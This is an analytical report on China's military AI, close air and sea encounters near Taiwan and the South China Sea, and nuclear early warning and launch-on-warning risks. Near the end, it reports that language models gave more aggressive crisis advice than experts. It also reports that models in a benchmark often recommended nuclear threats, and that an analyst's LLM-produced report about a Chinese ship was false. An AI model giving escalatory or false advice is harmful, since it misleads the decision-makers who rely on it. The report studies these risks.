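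The most detailed evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to invite bids from Chinese companies. In the requests about targeting, the PLA mostly wanted help to find, identify and track targets. In several, it sought software that combines data from different sensors to follow surface ships. It also made many requests for systems that detect submarines.

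The PLA also wanted to learn the normal patterns of shipping from the identification signals that merchant vessels broadcast. Those patterns could give software another way to recognise merchant ships, which could reduce mistakes. They would help less in a war, when crews may switch off their transmitters or broadcast false positions.

A few requests sought technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, but only for targets on land. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA would be unlikely to buy through public notices aimed at new suppliers. The lack of a request for a smart anti-ship missile is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

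The requests show what the PLA wanted but not whether it received it. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers did not count requests by task, and they did not cite individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. This makes their interpretation hard for others to check. The researchers also caution that the Chinese term for "target detection" can simply mean detecting objects.

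At least some of this demand has led to contracts. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, an earlier CSET study found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that state-owned companies led, but newer suppliers also had a substantial part. A contract is stronger evidence than a request, though the supplier can still deliver software that fails.

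American officials describe faster progress. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds spoke about China at a defence forum in California in early December. Rounds said China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system that links sensors to weapons, and adding AI to it at "a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". He also said war could now start much more quickly. Rounds sits on the Senate armed services and intelligence committees, so he may have seen classified evidence, but he gave none in public. Admiral Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, also spoke of being surprised by China, but he was talking about its test of a missile interceptor in space.

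Errors in this network could spread further than errors in a single seeker. If software misidentified a tanker in a satellite picture as an American aircraft carrier, other programs might use that label to direct a drone, plan a missile attack and brief a general. The general might think several sources had confirmed the sighting when all of them depended on the same mistake. He or she could then order an attack, or conclude that American forces were moving into position to attack.

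Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such software could increase the risk of miscalculation. They think the PLA may be particularly drawn to it because Chinese leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), they add that militaries may try to deceive each other's AI, for example by flooding social media with false signals, and that this could cause inadvertent escalation. If American forces fed false ship positions into China's network to protect their carriers, Chinese missiles might hit other ships at those positions.

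### Would better recognition mean fewer wrong targets?

This software could make fewer mistakes than the older seekers it would replace. A seeker that turns towards the strongest radar echo may steer towards a large tanker instead of a destroyer. A missile that picked one of the 205 ships in the example at random would choose a merchant ship 98% of the time. Software that is wrong 46% of the time would cut that risk by more than half. It could also help with accidents. In 2016 a missile that Taiwan's navy fired by mistake hit a fishing boat, and a missile able to recognise small civilian vessels might avoid them. Many of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study expected AI to make targeting more precise.

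The network and the seeker could also check each other. Suppose a missile may attack only if software on a satellite and software in its seeker both label the ship a warship, and that each has the error rates in the example. If their mistakes are independent, both will correctly label about 4.5 of the 5 warships, but both will mislabel another ship as a warship only 0.02 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.08 times on average. The share of wrong labels falls from 46% to less than 2%, while the number of warships found falls only slightly.

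The improvement depends on the two programs making different mistakes. The satellite and the seeker view a ship from different angles and may use different kinds of sensor, so both are unlikely to mistake a tanker for a warship for the same reason. But if engineers trained both programs on the same small collection of warship pictures, or if someone designed a decoy to fool both, the second check might add little. In the worst case, the share of wrong labels would stay close to 46% while officers believed it was below 2%.

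Crews with older missiles can avoid hitting bystanders by firing only when they know where the target is and few other ships are near it. Better recognition would make those shots safer, but it might also persuade commanders to fire into crowded shipping lanes that they would once have avoided. Ten missiles fired into the waters in the example would hit four or five merchant ships on average, if each picked at random from the ships the software labelled as targets. If commanders with older missiles had held their fire there, they would have hit no merchant ships.

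Some Chinese specialists cited in Bresnick's study warned that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, hit China's own forces or widen a war, and at least one urged caution in using it. These specialists do not set the PLA's rules, and China has not published the error rate it would accept before letting a missile choose a ship.

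## Close encounters near Taiwan and in the South China Sea

A missile can select the wrong ship only after someone has fired it, and crews in the region's close encounters almost never fire missiles. No public evidence shows that AI-guided missiles played a part in any of the four encounters below, but these encounters show how crews and governments behaved when something went wrong and how much time they had to think.

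### Hainan, April 2001

On 1 April 2001, two Chinese J-8 fighters intercepted an EP-3, a slow four-engined American surveillance plane, about 110 kilometres from Hainan Island. One fighter came too close and hit it. The fighter broke up and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell more than two kilometres before its crew regained control and landed, without permission, at a Chinese base on Hainan.

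Washington believed that the EP-3 had the right to be there and that the Chinese pilot, Wang, had misjudged a close pass. The American pilot said the plane had been flying straight and level on autopilot. Beijing regarded such flights as spying on its coast and said the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter.

China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing. The governments had time to negotiate the wording because the plane was on the ground and neither side had to decide within minutes. Chinese forces had much less time when the American military plane approached their base without permission, and they let it land. An air defence system programmed to treat every foreign military aircraft approaching without permission as hostile might have shot it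 down.

### Scarborough Shoal, August 2025

The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision* describes the collision of 11 August 2025, which was between two Chinese ships. Two Philippine coast guard ships were escorting a supply vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. A Chinese coast guard cutter chased one of them, the *Suluan*, with its water cannon running. The Chinese destroyer *Guilin* crossed at high speed from the right to cut the *Suluan* off. The *Suluan* accelerated out of the way, which left the destroyer directly in front of the cutter. The cutter hit the destroyer and crushed about nine metres of its own bow.

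Both Chinese captains probably expected the *Suluan* to slow down or turn. According to AsiaOne's *Timeline* (2026), a Reuters chronology, Manila blamed the crash on China's "dangerous manoeuvres". Two days later, China said it had driven away an American destroyer near the shoal, while the US Navy said its ship had acted within international law.

The Philippine coast guard offered to help the damaged Chinese cutter. Beijing said nothing about casualties for a year, until the police force that runs China's coast guard named two members, aged 21 and 25, in August 2026 who had died that day. Beijing had no foreign attacker to punish, and its silence kept the deaths from becoming a public grievance. If the *Guilin* had hit the *Suluan* instead, Filipinos might have died, and Manila could have asked Washington for help under their defence treaty.

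### Southeast of Okinawa, December 2025

On 6 December 2025, J-15 fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* pointed their radars at Japanese F-15s that had taken off to monitor them. Japan's defence ministry reported two episodes. The first lasted about three minutes in the afternoon, and the second continued intermittently for about half an hour in the evening.

A fighter uses its radar to search for other aircraft and to aim missiles at them. When a radar beam strikes an aircraft, its pilot gets a warning. The pattern of the beam may suggest that the other pilot is aiming, but it cannot show whether that pilot intends to fire. Japan said the Chinese pilots had gone beyond what safe flight required. China said its pilots had been using search radar normally during announced training, and that the Japanese had come too close.

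The Japanese pilots did not fire, and Tokyo protested through diplomats. The two governments never agreed on what had happened. The South China Morning Post's *China says it warned off multiple Japanese ‘provocations’ during carrier drills* (Wei, 2026) reports that Chinese state television showed footage of further encounters around the *Liaoning* in June 2026, again presenting the Japanese as the provokers. China's military was still complaining of Japanese provocations in the first week of December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Japan's military rejects China's accusation of 'provocative acts'* (2026).

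### Second Thomas Shoal, July 2026

The most serious incident of 2026 on the public record was a confrontation at Second Thomas Shoal that involved no missile, radar or gun. The Philippines keeps a small navy crew there on the *Sierra Madre*, an old ship that is aground on the shoal. On 20 July, eight people in a Chinese coast guard inflatable came close to the ship and took pictures. According to the Philippine military, as reported in *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor in disputed shoal* (Gomez, 2026), the Chinese then hit a Filipino sailor on the head several times with a wooden baton. *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026) describes the two crews as coming to blows, which suggests a less one-sided fight.

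China claims the shoal and wants the *Sierra Madre* removed, while Manila sees the ship's crew as defending Philippine territory. Philippine officials praised the sailors for avoiding anything that could have escalated the fight. Their restraint mattered because President Marcos had said in 2024 that the deliberate killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war.

Other incidents that year came closer to a missile launch. The Philippines accused a Chinese navy ship of aiming its fire-control radar at a Philippine vessel in March, according to AsiaOne's chronology. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes a confrontation between the two navies in June. Most confrontations at these reefs involve coast guard ships, which carry water cannon and light guns. Navy ships making the same dangerous manoeuvres can sink each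 other from beyond the horizon.

### How often such encounters happen

The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon decided which intercepts counted as risky, and Beijing would dispute many of them. American officials described the intercepts as a centralised campaign, and reported fewer after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks. If the officials were right, Chinese leaders can reduce the danger when they want to.

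In August 2026, a Chinese air force spokesman warned that Philippine flights over Scarborough Shoal were "highly likely to cause misunderstandings and misjudgments" (Xinhua, *China warns Philippines over aircraft trespassing Huangyan Dao*, 2026). In October, Manila said a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft, while Beijing accused the aircraft of entering the airspace illegally (CNA, *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter*, 2026). Both governments see a risk of miscalculation, but each expects the other to remove it by leaving the area.

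The numbers are much larger around Taiwan, though most flights do not come close to a collision. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) gives Taiwanese government figures of 294 Chinese military flights in November and about 2,560 in the first eleven months of the year. China's air force and navy carried out four joint patrols in November, but the busiest day of the year, 2 November, when Taiwan counted 49 aircraft, did not include one. Software that learned to judge danger from the number of aircraft would have rated 2 November the most dangerous day of the year, even though nothing happened.

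Exercises make it harder to judge China's intentions. On 29 December 2025, China began "Justice Mission 2025" around Taiwan, with patrols and zones closed for live fire the next day. Erickson thought it might be a rehearsal for parts of a blockade. Taiwan counted 130 aircraft on the first day and 27 rockets fired from the Chinese coast on the second. Crews knew where to expect fire because China had announced the closed zones, but they could not be sure the exercise would remain an exercise, since a real blockade might begin with the same patrols and closures.

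A predictable flight path can help a government stay calm. During an exercise in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles over Taiwan. Taiwan's defence ministry did not sound air-raid sirens, explaining that the missiles passed high above the atmosphere and posed no danger to the ground below. A glider on the same heading could still have turned down towards Taipei, so the ministry would have had less reason to leave the sirens off.

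### How long a crew would have

A ship's radar stands well above the water, so the distance at which it first detects a low-flying missile is the sum of two horizons:

d = √(2rh₁) + √(2rh₂)

where r is the Earth's radius and h₁ and h₂ are the two heights. With a radar 30 metres up and a missile at 10 metres, d is about 31 kilometres. A missile flying at 1 kilometre per second covers that in 31 seconds, and one at 0.3 kilometres per second in about 103. A glider fired from 600 kilometres away at an average of 2 kilometres per second takes five minutes.

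The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. These calculations assume they need 8 seconds of radar data to be sure the object is real, their interceptor averages 1 kilometre per second, and the interceptor must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. They must fire at the fast missile by the time it is 10 kilometres away, 21 seconds after they first detect it. The table gives the time left for a decision. For the glider, it assumes a satellite alert reaches the ship three minutes after launch.

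| Weapon | Time from warning to impact | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 1 km per second | 31 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile, 0.3 km per second | 103 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Glider from 600 km, 2 km per second | 2 minutes | About 1 minute 45 seconds |

In thirteen seconds, a trained officer can approve a computer's recommendation but hardly has time to question it. This is why navies already let ships' defences fire automatically at incoming missiles in some situations, using programmed rules that long predate machine learning.

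Firing back at the ship that launched the missile is a separate decision, and the captain does not have to make it within 13 seconds. A captain whose own ship survives can wait, but one who expects to sink may want to fire first or let software return fire at once. That choice affects crisis stability far more than automatic defence does.

In close encounters the ships are usually much nearer than 31 kilometres. From 5 kilometres, the fast missile arrives in five seconds. A crew that waited for a launch would have almost no defence, so software protecting a ship at that range would have to judge the signs that precede it, such as a radar beam, a sudden turn or an opening hatch. People disputed these signs in the real cases. China and Japan still disagree about what the J-15 pilots were doing with their radars, and nobody can train a program to recognise hostile intent from examples that the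 two governments label in opposite ways.

### Would software have judged better?

People under pressure make mistakes too. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. In March 2003, by contrast, the computer system of an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

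Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call the habit behind the second case automation bias, in which people surrender their judgement to a machine. They warn that automation bias and pressure to fight at machine speed could each make unintended escalation more likely. They also note that rule-based systems often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. But they think automation can help if it gives people more time to decide by processing information quickly. They also point out that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation.

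Even a small error rate matters when encounters are common. Suppose that software watched 180 close intercepts, the Pentagon's two-year figure, and wrongly reported an attack in one of every 200. The chance of at least one false report would be

1 − 0.995¹⁸⁰ ≈ 59%

If the software could fire without approval, that would also be the chance of a shooting. If a person had to approve each shot and rejected nine false reports in ten, the chance would fall to about 9%. If crews trusted the software more and rejected only half, the chance would be about 36%. The error rate is an assumption, and a missile fired by mistake might miss. But the example shows that human approval reduces the risk only to the extent that crews are willing to overrule the software.

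### Bombers and ships that carry several kinds of missile

Connell reports H-6K bombers on two of the November patrols around Taiwan, and AsiaOne's chronology lists two H-6 bombers near Scarborough Shoal in March 2025. Erickson notes that H-6Ns flew with Russian bombers on joint patrols in 2024, the first time nuclear-capable Chinese bombers had done so. On radar, an H-6N may look the same as a conventional H-6K.

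A pilot who flies alongside a bomber can often identify it and its payload better than a radar operator can. The H-6N has a refuelling probe on its nose and a recess under its body for its large missile. Intercepts at a safe distance therefore reduce uncertainty about what a bomber is carrying, although careless ones can cause collisions. An uncrewed aircraft with a good camera could collect the same evidence without risking a pilot. Commanders who relied instead on software that classified bombers from radar alone might lose their best evidence.

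When a Chinese surface ship launches a missile, the uncertainty is mostly about which type of conventional missile it is. Kristensen and colleagues assign no nuclear weapons to China's surface ships. But a destroyer like the *Guilin* carries air defence, anti-ship and land-attack missiles in launch tubes under closed hatches. In the first seconds after a launch, a nearby crew may not know whether the missile is aimed at them, at an aircraft or at a target on land.

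China is also putting faster missiles on more ships. The Star's *What China’s hypersonic anti-ship missile fired from a smaller destroyer signals* (2026) reported a successful launch of a hypersonic missile from one of the navy's smaller destroyers. An American captain who meets such a ship can no longer assume that its missiles are slow, and may set the American ship's defences to react sooner, even if that particular destroyer carries only slower missiles.

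### What war games have found

Researchers cannot safely test automated forces in a real crisis, so they have used wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes an early wargame about a conflict in which militaries used AI and autonomous systems widely. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give the machines.

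In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the machines' settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put bombers on alert. This is risky because the same settings also make the machines more likely to fire. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The Filipino sailors' restraint in July was a signal of this kind.

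They also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since a government that risks its people's lives shows more commitment. In a tense encounter, however, uncrewed aircraft may be the better choice. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the predicted 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. China could not have held a crew in 2001 if a drone had been flying the EP-3's mission.

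One exploratory game can show how automation might cause escalation, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen, since other players might have chosen differently. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the broader fear of "flash wars", fights that software could widen before people had time to intervene.

Later games by Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues complicate this. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis in which cyberattacks might disable nuclear command systems. Fear of such an attack did not push players to use nuclear weapons at once, but it encouraged some to hand launch authority to subordinates or machines in advance. Overconfidence was the greater danger, since players who held a cyber weapon against the enemy's command system were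 more willing to attack its nuclear forces.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and its instructions. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study, so its results are a poor guide to how current models would behave. A navy could still run the same comparison before letting software advise a captain.

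### How much Chinese commanders may decide for themselves

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws partly on interviews with people from six countries who have dealt with the PLA directly. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Party leaders value this arrangement because it reinforces their control, but Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and make it harder for units to respond quickly and take initiative. They also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for. Erickson reports a similar Pentagon judgement about strikes that need several services to act together quickly.

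A captain who needs approval from above is less likely to start a war out of anger, but may also be slow to back away when a manoeuvre goes wrong if orders require the ship to keep pressing the other vessel. The August 2025 collision is consistent with poor coordination between services, since the destroyer belonged to the navy and the cutter to a police force. But it is only one case, and two ships of the same navy could have made the same mistake.

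Slow approval also gives the PLA a reason to automate. If two officers cannot agree within 13 seconds, Beijing has to give one of them more authority, accept that some ships will fail to defend themselves, or automate the decision. Corruption in the PLA is a reason for caution about automation. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among its possible effects. If anyone falsified the tests of an automated system in the same way, commanders might trust it in situations where it had never worked.

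Purges make the direction of change harder to predict. According to Jones and colleagues, China has removed many operational commanders, including some from the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. New commanders may ask permission for everything, or may act tough to prove their loyalty.

Jones and colleagues recommend that in wartime the United States attack PLA networks aggressively to create uncertainty and discord among commanders. These attacks could weaken Chinese operations but also prevent Beijing from ordering a ship to hold fire. Schneider's players suggest another risk, that Chinese leaders who expected to lose contact with their forces might give captains, or the software on their ships, advance authority to decide when to shoot.

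## China's fear that American AI could find its nuclear missiles

China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so its ability to retaliate depends on enough of them surviving an American attack. Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces find and destroy China's missiles before it can fire them. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a November 2026 review by The New York Times, whose correspondent Chris Buckley read more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

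These studies are better evidence of what researchers think than of what Xi Jinping believes. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports doubts that nuclear specialists have much influence on Xi's decisions. But if China's leaders share the fear, it could change what they do in a crisis, even if American AI is less capable than they think.

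### Which missiles AI could help to find

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. Anyone can find them in commercial satellite pictures, so AI adds little there. It could matter more for submarines and for missiles on trucks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists inventory assigns 188 warheads to 132 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles. If an American attack destroyed a share f of them, and missile defences stopped a share d of the warheads that the rest fired, the number getting through would be

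188 × (1 − f) × (1 − d)

The table assumes that the defences stop half.

| Share of mobile missiles destroyed | Warheads left | Warheads getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 47 |
| 90% | 19 | 9 |
| 95% | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 1 |

Finding 95% of the launchers instead of 90% halves the number of warheads left. If Chinese planners already assume that the United States can find most of their launchers, even a small improvement in American software looks very dangerous to them. No public evidence shows that the United States could find 90% of the launchers. The table also leaves out the silos and up to 72 warheads on submarines. Kristensen and colleagues report that a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific in July 2026.

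Chinese specialists disagree about how much AI would help an attacker. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (China Brief, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation survey of their writing, cites a warning in the PLA's newspaper that drone swarms could get through air defences and attack missiles, command links and warning sensors. Sceptics answer that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy reinforced silos and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves. Some analysts expect cheap underwater drones to wait at narrow sea passages and follow missile submarines. Others doubt that anyone could deploy enough of them to cover the ocean.

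### The 90-second claim

Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Nobody has measured this, and Stanciuc's summary of their estimate mentions no test or American document that supports it. American officials have described more modest aims. According to War on the Rocks, General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, said AI could automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up data sharing with allies.

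Faster processing could give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile lands 30 minutes after launch and officers need 10 minutes to analyse the warning and prepare options. The president has at most 20 minutes to decide. If software cuts the officers' work to one minute, the president has at most 29 minutes.

The Chinese researchers' fear makes more sense if the United States is the attacker and uses the extra speed to strike launchers as soon as it finds them. Even then, China has more to fear from continuous tracking than from faster decisions. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres per hour, and the American decision and the missile's flight take 30 minutes each, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres when the missile arrives. A 90-second decision shrinks the circle to about 1,400 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within three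 kilometres, the attacker would need about 180 warheads to cover the first circle and still about 50 to cover the second. Roads and hills would limit where the launcher could go, but the attacker would do much better by tracking it continuously and correcting the missile's course.

### Moving launchers and loading warheads

If Chinese leaders believed during a crisis over Taiwan that American software could locate their mobile missiles, they might order the launchers to leave their bases and scatter. They would want only to protect the missiles, but they would give the same order before an attack. American officers might respond with more surveillance flights, which Beijing could interpret as a search for targets. If some of the launchers were DF-26s, the Americans could not be sure which ones carried nuclear warheads.

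The leaders might then have warheads fitted to the missiles earlier than planned, because a convoy carrying warheads from storage to launch units would be an easy target once fighting began. Cheng lists three changes in China's forces that might show it was abandoning its no-first-use pledge: fitting warheads to missiles, raising alert levels and practising launches that do not follow an enemy nuclear strike. In this crisis American analysts would see the first two, even though China only wanted to be able to retaliate.

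Cheng finds some evidence of both changes even in peacetime but still concludes that China is keeping its pledge, since the same changes would help it respond faster to a nuclear attack. An American official might be less willing to accept that explanation in a crisis. Analysts also lack a firm peacetime count of deployed warheads for comparison. Kristensen and colleagues estimate 34, compared with SIPRI's 24 in 2024, but stress that their estimate is very uncertain. It rests partly on American intelligence reports about exercises and on private suggestions by US officials that submarines on patrol might carry nuclear-armed missiles.

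Moving launchers and warheads takes hours or days. That leaves time for the harmful responses that Acton describes, but also for governments to ask each other what is going on. Scattering the launchers might calm Chinese leaders, who would have less reason to fire early if they thought their missiles were safe. The danger comes mainly from how the United States responds, especially if its response convinces Beijing that the launchers are still easy to find.

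### Launching before an attack lands

Leaders who do not trust their missiles to survive an attack may prefer to launch them while enemy missiles are still in the air. China has been adding to the warning satellites and radars described earlier, which would let it do this. The Department of War reports that China probably launched two more satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. The department believes more than 100 silos are already loaded, while Kristensen and colleagues think China has produced only about half the warheads it will need for all 320 silos.

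Specialists disagree about whether China has already adopted launch on warning. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Logan and Saunders (2025) find that China has the warning sensors, ready-to-fire missiles and fast command system needed for a basic version, but they see no sign that the PLA has made the change. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it now. Liang notes that China's November 2025 white paper does not confirm the Pentagon's claim.

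Chinese statements about launch on warning are also inconsistent. A 2013 military textbook said that China could launch after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles at it, and that this would not break its no-first-use pledge. A 2020 textbook with the same title omitted the passage but still called for a high state of alert. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the pledge and urged every nuclear-armed state to give it up.

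Chinese leaders would have little time to decide whether to launch their missiles before an American strike hit. An American intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach China. Suppose Chinese forces need five minutes to pass on and carry out a launch order, and their missiles need two more to get clear of the explosions. Leaders alerted by satellites four minutes after the American launch would then have 19 minutes to decide. If they waited for a radar that detects the warheads 12 minutes before impact, they would have only five. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave them four minutes even if they relied on satellites alone.

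Xi would probably have to make the decision personally. Cheng thinks Xi is unlikely to let commanders launch on their own authority, because he has centralised power and has doubts about the PLA. The Department of War reports that in 2023 China replaced senior Rocket Force officers with officers from the navy and air force, and that corruption has contributed to faults such as malfunctioning silo lids. If Xi doubts that the missiles will work after an attack, he has another reason to fire them before the attack lands.

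American analysts could easily misinterpret these preparations, because China would need missiles that can launch within minutes both to respond to a warning and to carry out a surprise attack.

### Using software to judge a warning

Leaders would have little time to respond to a warning. According to China Brief, some Chinese specialists think AI could give them more time by quickly screening warning data, separating real warnings from false ones and suggesting responses. If it worked, AI would make launch on warning less dangerous.

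Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, identified several ways in which AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Other Chinese writers cited by China Brief fear that nuclear warning software would have too little good data to learn from. Enemies might also feed it misleading information, or use faked videos of leaders to deceive intelligence services. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology add that an AI-assisted cyberattack could quickly paralyse nuclear systems, before anyone could tell who was responsible. Leaders might then feel pressure to use their missiles while they still could, especially if they relied on launch on warning.

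The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, even if people still make the final decision. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, describes a similar case outside nuclear command, in which an American analyst's report about a Chinese ship, produced with a language model, was false.

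*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018), the analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings mentioned earlier, found more concern about missing a real attack than about false alarms. This concern is understandable in a country that fears losing its nuclear forces in a first strike, but acting on it could be dangerous.

Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 1% chance of a real attack each day. The software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

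(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

If engineers make the software more sensitive, so that it detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 100, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 50%. This reduces the share of missed attacks by less than one percentage point. In peacetime, when a real attack is much less likely, nearly all alarms would be false with either setting.

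A second sensor would solve much of this problem. Suppose leaders act only when satellites and radars both indicate an attack, and both sensors use the more sensitive setting. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on only one in 10,000 days without an attack. They would still jointly detect 99.8% of real attacks, and about 99% of their joint alarms would be real.

The Jamestown Foundation judges that China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two sensors to agree, though it has the equipment to apply one. PLA researchers have instead studied software that combines data from many sensors into a single assessment. This can be faster and can compensate for a faulty sensor, but an officer who sees only the result may not know whether it came from two sensors detecting a missile or from an error in one. If the software relied mostly on satellites, a satellite error could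 still produce a high-confidence false alarm.

Chinese researchers know that early-warning systems can raise false alarms. Specialists at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites. A writer in the PLA's newspaper cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation, and the Jamestown Foundation thinks China is unlikely to do so. But the foundation also reports that a Rocket Force researcher won praise for removing security measures that had slowed the command process, and it found more interest in technical fixes than in rules that might slow a launch. Its conclusion that China lacks such a rule is tentative, because China would have good reason to keep one secret.

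### Why China is building a larger arsenal

China's fear that the United States could destroy its missiles is older than today's AI, and Hui Zhang argues that this fear is the main reason China has enlarged its arsenal. China's 1965 missile plan assigned each type of missile to particular enemies. The DF-3, for example, was meant to hit Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat. In the 1980s, once Chinese leaders judged that their force could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building more weapons and producing material for warheads. They had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but it was then close to being an ally.

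Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and Zhang says it settled the size of the new nuclear force during military reforms in 2015–16. The arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 today. If those dates are right, fear of recent American AI cannot have started the expansion, though it could encourage China to expand the arsenal further. Zhang expects its final size to depend heavily on how far the United States develops its missile defences and its ability to strike Chinese nuclear forces.

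American officials are more suspicious. In 2021 the head of US Strategic Command called the expansion a "strategic breakout". Christopher Yeaw, a US official, said China could reach "parity" with the United States in as little as four or five years, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026). The Department of War believes that Beijing also wants its nuclear forces to discourage conventional intervention in a war.

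The parity forecast looks doubtful if it refers to warhead numbers. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads. By SIPRI's estimates, China added about 20 in 2025 and would have to add nearly 240 a year to reach 1,800 by January 2031. Even to meet the Pentagon's forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030, it would have to add about 95 a year. Cheng also thinks China is probably not seeking parity.

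Better evidence supports the Pentagon's concern about limited nuclear war. The Department of War believes that China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons for limited strikes on military targets. Smaller warheads would do little to help China's missiles survive an American attack. Zhang's explanation accounts well for the silos and the larger number of missiles, but less well for these weapons. China may have begun the expansion to protect its ability to retaliate and later found other uses for the larger force.

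Which explanation American officials believe would affect how they judge the crisis described above. An official who accepted Zhang's account would probably see the launchers leaving their bases as an attempt to protect them, while one who believed that China was preparing for limited nuclear war would be quicker to see the start of an attack.

### How language models answer questions about nuclear crises

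Command staffs might also use language models to compare possible responses in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is the largest test of how models answer such questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises that could escalate and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the decision-maker's country to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight American and Chinese models five times.

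In the crisis scenarios, each model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. On average, the models chose one of these two options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

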